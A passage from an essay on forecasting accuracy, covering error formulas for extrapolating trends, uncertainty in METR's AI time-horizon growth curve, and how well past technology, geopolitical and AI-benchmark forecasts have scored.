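This is a *random walk with drift*. The shocks are permanent, so one unusually good year lowers the starting point for all later years.

A forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes as an estimate of μ and extends it for τ years. This forecast can go wrong in two ways. There will be τ new shocks, which nobody can know yet, and together they have a variance of τK². The estimate of the drift will also be somewhat off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and since the forecaster applies the same wrong drift for τ years, the resulting error has a variance of τ²K²/m. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

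expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Dividing by K² makes steady and erratic technologies comparable. Ten years ahead, the result is 10 + 20 = 30 with five years of data and 10 + 5 = 15 with twenty. A forecaster who has only past costs cannot get it below 10, however many years of data there are, because that part comes from future shocks.

The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short record can make a technology look much steadier than it is. Allowing for this multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), so 30 becomes 60 and 15 becomes about 17.

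The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. At that rate, the price should fall by a factor of 2.7 in ten years. The simple formula gives a ten-year forecast a typical error of a factor of 2.3 with five years of data and 1.8 with twenty. With only five years of data, the actual fall could easily be as small as a factor of 1.2 or as large as a factor of 6.2.

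Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household goods and milk. For each past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. This seems to be because shocks are not independent, since a good year tends to follow a good year. The model fitted well once it included this effect, with the strength chosen to match the errors. Longer histories of up to 16 years gave better forecasts, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable.

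The test somewhat favors the method. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. The results show how well people can extend a trend for technologies that keep improving. Even for these, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

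The technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic. A ten-year forecast made with the simple formula and five years of data would typically be off by about 12% for the price of American milk, but by a factor of more than 90 for the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than anything else in the data. Because the expected fall in that cost was more than 4,000-fold, the forecaster would still have been right to expect sequencing to become much cheaper, but the size of the fall would have been very uncertain.

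### How a change of trend shortens the record

All this assumes the drift is constant. If it changed two years ago, the older data measure a trend that no longer exists, and only the last two years of data are usable. The squared error for a forecast ten years ahead is then 10 + 50 = 60, twice the figure for five years of data. The correction for estimating K also becomes infinite when there are three or fewer yearly changes, so anyone who gives a narrow margin of error for a forecast from such a short record is relying on some other assumption.

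Measuring prices more often, say monthly, would give a much better estimate of how erratic the technology is, but no better estimate of its drift. We estimate drift by averaging the changes in price, and every value between the first and last cancels out of that average, so only waiting for a longer record can improve the estimate.

Discarding the old data may not even improve the forecast. Suppose we have twenty years of solar prices, and prices stopped falling two years ago. The average change over the last two years is the only unbiased estimate of the trend, but two years of shocks make it noisy. Its expected squared error is about 0.011, compared with 0.009 for the full twenty-year average, so a forecaster would do slightly better using all twenty years. With four years of new data, the recent average would be better, but in practice the forecaster doesn't know when the trend changed,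 or whether it changed at all.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known growth curve in AI raises all of these problems. It comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where the length is the time a human expert needs. This is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, has each AI system attempt them, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour time horizon means METR expects the system to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The system itself is often several times faster than the expert.

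*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and that it might have been growing faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 12-fold at the first rate and about 300-fold at the second.

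In February 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Two years of growth at the slower rate would raise that to about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The faster rate would raise it to about 3,500 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. The two rates differ much less in when they would reach a given horizon. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over seven doublings, or 4.2 years at the slower rate and 1.8 years at the faster one. When growth is exponential, people who disagree moderately about when a quantity will reach a given level can disagree greatly about how large it will be on a given date.

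The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, so the uncertainty about the curve's position in February was as large as two years of growth at the slower rate. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

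Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. A trend line that starts in 2024 so includes part of the easy stretch, which may make the growth since then look faster than it was.

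METR found that an exponential fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but those data end before most of the period in which growth may have accelerated. It rejects the logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. Sandberg and colleagues also give the second reason, and it is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling. But there could still be a ceiling, since a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit the data just as well as an exponential.

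The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require more judgment. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, which would mean 64-fold growth in two years, far from both 12 and 300.

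Even a perfect measurement would cover only some kinds of work. METR explains that most of the tasks behind its chart come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, a computer can check the result, and the human experts start without the background knowledge an employee would have. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He points to OpenAI's own research work, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it covers only a few months at one company, an even shorter record than METR's.

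The trend itself also seems to have changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the findings of METR's 11-week investigation into Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, and thought AI's contribution was increasing.

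If that is right, there is only about a year of data on the new trend. By analogy with Farmer and Lafond's formula, which they tested on costs rather than benchmark scores, that is too little to forecast far ahead. It is also too little to tell whether growth sped up once or is still accelerating. The growth rate may have risen once and then stayed at its new level, in which case two more years would bring as much progress as 3 to 5.6 years did at the old pace. Or better AI may keep speeding up the research that produces it, much as von Foerster and his colleagues thought a larger population would keep speeding up its own growth. Two years would then bring more progress, but a single year of scores isn't enough to estimate how much more or how long the acceleration would last.

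## How accurate long-range and technology forecasts have been

There is surprisingly little good evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts have been, even though people were making them decades before METR drew its chart and many of the dates they named have now passed. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and concluded in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it was hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more.

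Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Few forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Since hardly anyone planned to check the results, forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate.

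The worst gap in the evidence, for measuring an edge, is that for most old forecasts nobody recorded what other people would have predicted or what a simple rule would have given for the same question. For example, in 1980 forecasters predicted that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion. Assuming that the growth rate of the late 1970s, about 1.8% a year, would hold from 1975 onwards would have given 6.4 billion, so the forecasters had hardly any edge over a simple rule, though their forecast was close.

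### Political experts and the dart-throwing chimp

Tetlock's study of political experts, published as a book in 2005, avoided most of these problems. His questions had a fixed set of answers that covered every possibility, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts with chance. He also compared them with a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

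The average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than a simple rule, according to an article Tetlock co-wrote, which is excerpted in *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. But the experts fell into two overlapping groups. Those who applied one big idea to everything did clearly worse than chance, while those who drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves narrowly beat chance and sometimes the simple rule.

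Results from early forecasting competitions make it less surprising that such a crude rule could beat experts. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) recounts how simple methods for extending a series of numbers beat far more sophisticated ones in those competitions. The sophisticated methods fitted the past too closely, including its random variation. Simple methods also tend to suffer less when the process behind the numbers changes, which makes them hard to beat in times of rapid change. Sophisticated methods have since caught up, partly because some now have enormous amounts of data to learn from.

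Tetlock rejects the claim, often made in popular accounts of his findings, including one in Communications of the ACM, that experts do no better than chance. In a later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), he accepts that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that they had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but he disputes the broader claim.

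Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that the "long-term" forecasts in the 2005 study mostly looked only three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Yet people also cite the study as evidence that forecasting fails beyond about five years, and Tetlock himself wrote in 2015 that his experts' accuracy had declined toward chance at that distance. Accuracy did fall as forecasts looked further ahead, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim.

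How fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead may also depend on who is forecasting. In Tetlock's next project, a series of tournaments, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at predicting a question's outcome a year before it closed. *Superforecasters*, people chosen for their top accuracy in those tournaments, did substantially better than chance a year out, and about as well as they did four months out.

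### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Some of the questions Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 were about events up to 25 years ahead, and the last came due in 2022. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or countries would break up.

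Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always gave change a probability of 0%. The other always gave the actual frequency of change, such as 12% for new nuclear powers over 25 years. The second rule is a harsh comparison because nobody could have known that frequency in advance. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
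|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat both rules on both topics. Over five years, their judgment gave them no advantage on nuclear weapons, because Pakistan's tests in 1998 were the only change that counted in the scoring. India also tested that year, but the 1997 survey had not asked about India.

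On nuclear weapons, the experts also had an edge over the non-experts, who were themselves highly educated, and it came mostly from better resolution. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts had no edge at any horizon. A plausible reason for the difference, given in the paper, is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has a comparable science of how borders change. This is hard to test with only two topics.

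The forecasters also shared a difficulty with long horizons. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, and the risk stays constant, its chance over T such periods is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^T

which is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. People who gave at least 10% for the first five years generally raised their later probabilities by less than this. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

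These results are impressive given that forecasters spent about a minute on each country, but they rest on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The statistical test of the experts' edge treats all 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate evidence, even though a country that stayed non-nuclear for 25 years had also done so for 5 and 10. The edge is therefore less certain than the test suggests.

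The experts' scores relative to non-experts also depend on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and the experts' edge grew slightly. But the experts had put the chance of nuclear war in the ten years from 1997 at 5%, against the non-experts' 13%, and they scored better because no such war broke out. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over their 10-year and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war, against 0.73 for the non-experts.

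The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Their results still refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead. But we can't infer from them what share of the things we might want to know are as predictable as the spread of nuclear weapons.

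### Technology forecasts with a date

Nobody has studied long-range technology forecasts with comparable care. A 2013 review by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues covered forecasts that named the year of an event. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the review counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the named year. A forecast made in 1990 about 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2004 and 2016. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded about 38% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time. The reviewers had removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% doesn't include them.

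Whether 14% is better than chance depends on what we mean by chance. If the event in the example was equally likely to happen in any of the 40 years after 1990, it would fall between 2004 and 2016 about 30% of the time. If the period were 200 years instead, the figure would be about 6%. The 14% success rate falls between these figures, and we can't tell from the forecast which one to use.

Carie Mullins extended the review to 2,092 forecasts in a report for the Tauri Group. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, she found that six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, and that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded more often than those based on opinion. Muehlhauser found neither study's model of random guessing convincing. The advantage of trends over opinions doesn't depend on such a model, but trend forecasts may have done better partly because of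 the questions they addressed, since people can extrapolate only quantities that someone has been measuring.

Whether a forecast counts as right can also depend on the scoring rule. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000, so the forecast was wrong. But the concentration reached 380 around 2005, about five years late. That error is well within 30% of the 28-year horizon, so the forecast would count as a success under the rule of Fye and colleagues.

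Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, arrived at a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of which was a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed. They counted a forecast as entirely true if somebody, anywhere in the developed world, had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit.

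The paper contrasts this with the 14% in the earlier review, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose somebody predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and an army built it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their window would not open until about 2013.

The success rate rose further, to 81%, when a forecast needed only to be at least half true, and to 89% when it needed only to point towards a promising line of research, whether or not anyone had built the technology. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning statements like "X is possible by 2020 if research goes well" into "X will be available by 2020", so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

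Kott and Perconti also did not compare the forecasts with a simple rule. Most of the forecasts say that some technology will exist, so someone who saw the list in the 1990s and answered yes to everything would have scored about as well as the people who wrote it. The forecasters' skill, if they had any, lay in choosing what to put on the list. To measure it, we would need to know which important technologies they left off. Kott and Perconti did not count these, though they say that such an omission is as serious as a false prediction. Makridakis and colleagues make a similar complaint about technology forecasting in general, which they say failed to predict the computer, the Internet and the mobile phone even a few decades before they arrived.

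Comparing parts of the list is more informative, because the same judges applied the same rule to all of it. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Richard Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. He thought this was because both technologies were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

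If Albright is right, fast progress does not prevent people from forecasting a technology, as long as the progress is steady. Farmer and Lafond's results on falling costs also suggest this. Another possible explanation is that information technology is easier to build than a new kind of gun, so forecasts that it will exist would come true more often even if the forecasters had no special insight into it.

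In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next 30 years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right, according to Kott and Perconti. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, but 18 predictions are too few to estimate how much.

### How one futurist can score 86% or 7%

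Professional futurists forecast a wider range of subjects, and their scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading believer in the singularity, is the extreme case. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis gave him 86%, counting 115 of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. A sceptic who checked the list Diamandis had cited gave him 7%.

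Such a gap on one list must come largely from how generously each of them read the predictions. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it never came close to the rate he predicted. A generous judge could still give him credit for saying that medicine would go on lengthening lives, but a strict one would give him none. I think most readers would side with the strict judge, because people already expected medicine to improve.

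The choice of predictions matters as much. The same sceptic gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan earned his score by betting against other people's bold predictions. That is a sensible way to win bets, but it is a very different test from predicting future physics, as Kaku did. The sceptic took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked the people with good records from memory, and people tend to remember predictions that came true. Some futurists, such as John Naisbitt, got no score because their predictions were too vague.

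Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, took the results as a sign that futurists' record was fine. This need not contradict the low marks for Kurzweil and Kaku, because the people, predictions and judges all differed. We can't tell from these percentages whether a futurist did better than other people would have on the same questions. To find out, somebody would have to fix the list of questions in advance, collect other people's answers, and hide the names from the judges.

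### When people expected human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human abilities. They reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if its author gave a range. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, would become 2017, 24 years after he wrote.

Armstrong and Sotala analyzed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most popular range was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

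Most of these predictions had not come due by 2012, so the study could only compare the dates people gave, not score them. Experts and non-experts gave such similar dates that, whatever date turns out to be right, the experts as a group can't have been much more accurate, though a few individuals may have been.

The paper also points out that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these had looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence against the others, because a prediction of "in twenty years" that was wrong in 1960 could be right if made much later.

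Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly find out how they did, and nobody predicting the arrival of AI could do either. They also distinguished progress that takes only work and money from progress that needs a new idea. People estimate the first kind tolerably well, but mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem. Many authors predicted AI from the growth of computing power without showing that it needed no new ideas.

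The record therefore leaves the dispute over fast change largely open. Tetlock and colleagues found an edge over 25 years, but on a subject they had chosen because it changes slowly. People who scored long-range technology forecasts rarely had anyone else's answers to compare them with, so they usually could not have detected an edge.

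## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasts of AI progress since 2021 avoid most of the faults of older technology forecasts. People put probabilities on questions with dates and clear rules for settlement, and different groups often answered the same questions, so we can compare their accuracy. AI has also changed fast enough to be a fair test of forecasting during rapid change. Most of the settled questions concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI systems, and a few concern revenue, risk and public opinion. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at almost everything.

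### The benchmark that jumped in a day

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. He asked for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the outcomes.

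| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU scores fell in the far tails of the Hypermind forecasters' distributions, which means the forecasters had thought such fast progress extremely unlikely. They had expected a score a little above 50% on MATH in 2025, and AI reached that score three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse, though none of them had recorded their predictions.

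Luck made the MATH error look worse. Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question settled. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had settled a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may also explain some of their error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without the limit there was a 40% chance his MMLU range would have included the outcome, but a 90% chance that the MATH score would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, using software without the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

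Some forecasts were better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, yet the MMLU score was again far outside their range. They seem to have overlooked published research. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt estimated that a combination of two existing methods would already have scored 74.2%.

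### Specialists against superforecasters

The best comparison of AI specialists with superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

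| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these probabilities are best understood as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure, because about half of outcomes would exceed their median forecast. Both groups were therefore too cautious, but the specialists gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

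Steinhardt had already ranked the specialists above the superforecasters in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites his results as evidence on which types of forecaster predict AI best. But the tournament asked about 2024, so he could only compare their forecasts with the latest Metaculus forecast, not the outcome. The scores from 2025 are much better evidence, and they support his ranking.

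Part of the specialists' advantage may have come from hearing the news sooner, the kind of edge Crawford described. Minerva appeared around the time the tournament's first-round forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. The specialists' forecasts were much higher, perhaps simply because they knew about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round but still expected less progress than the specialists did.

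The specialists may also have been closer because people tend to expect fast progress in their own field. On climate technology this made them less accurate. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines captured only 10,000. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth only where progress was fast. We can't tell from the four AI questions how much of their advantage came from knowledge and how much from optimism.

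Across all the settled questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but predicting no change in AI benchmarks would have done terribly.

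Since then, superforecasters have become much less cautious about AI. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 the superforecasters and the other experts agreed on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The survey of April and May 2026 asked when AI would first complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2028 from the superforecasters and 2030 from the experts. This question hasn't been settled, so it isn't clear that the superforecasters have become more accurate, but they are no longer always the more cautious group.

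An expert median also hides a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Beating the median expert is therefore much easier than beating the best one, though it may not be possible to identify the best one in advance.

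### Whether forecasters learned to expect fast progress

A survey by the website AI Digest suggests that some forecasters corrected themselves after such large errors. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the site, forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

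| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
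| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly as many as should. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the true average may be slightly lower.) Five outcomes are too few to prove good calibration, however many people forecast them. But the result is a big improvement on 2021, when the outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecasts.

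The medians overstate how accurate the forecasts were. The FrontierMath median came within a percentage point of the outcome, partly because two errors cancelled out. In December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low. Forecasts made afterwards overcorrected slightly, with a median about 10% too high.

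Some of the other errors were more about how companies would behave than about the technology. On Cybench, many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers might attract unwelcome attention. The best published score rose by 47 percentage points, while the median forecaster had expected 27. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents guessed too high, expecting companies to compete so hard on a popular test that scores would approach the maximum.

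LEAP's experts were further off. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently reaching the 2030 forecast five years early.

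This is less impressive than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A system that would solve anywhere from about 12% to 62% of similar problems could plausibly get that score. The forecast was also for the best score by any system, which is more likely to be a lucky one. Earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that AI could solve. The forecast was still probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell whether AI was really five years early.

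LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are less sensitive to a single lucky score. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, panelists estimated the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

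The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to the rate METR had found since 2019. METR's estimate for the period since 2024, which was for time horizons at 50% reliability, was faster. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached about 11 hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have given recent data too little weight, though it was reasonable to lean towards the longer record given how uncertain the faster rate was.

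The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, opened a new survey for 2026 on 17 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions run to the end of December, and the answers will show whether the good results for 2025 were more than luck.

### Revenue, risk and usefulness

Outside the benchmarks, respondents to the 2025 survey guessed too high on some questions and too low on others. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, which is what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. They predicted $16 billion, and the outcome was almost twice that. The respondents expected AI to advance unusually fast, so most other people would probably have guessed even lower.

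An outdated starting figure caused some of the error. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold during the year.

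The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. They gave 60% for computer security, 65% for models' ability to act on their own and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, and OpenAI's decisions depend on its policy as well as on what its models can do.

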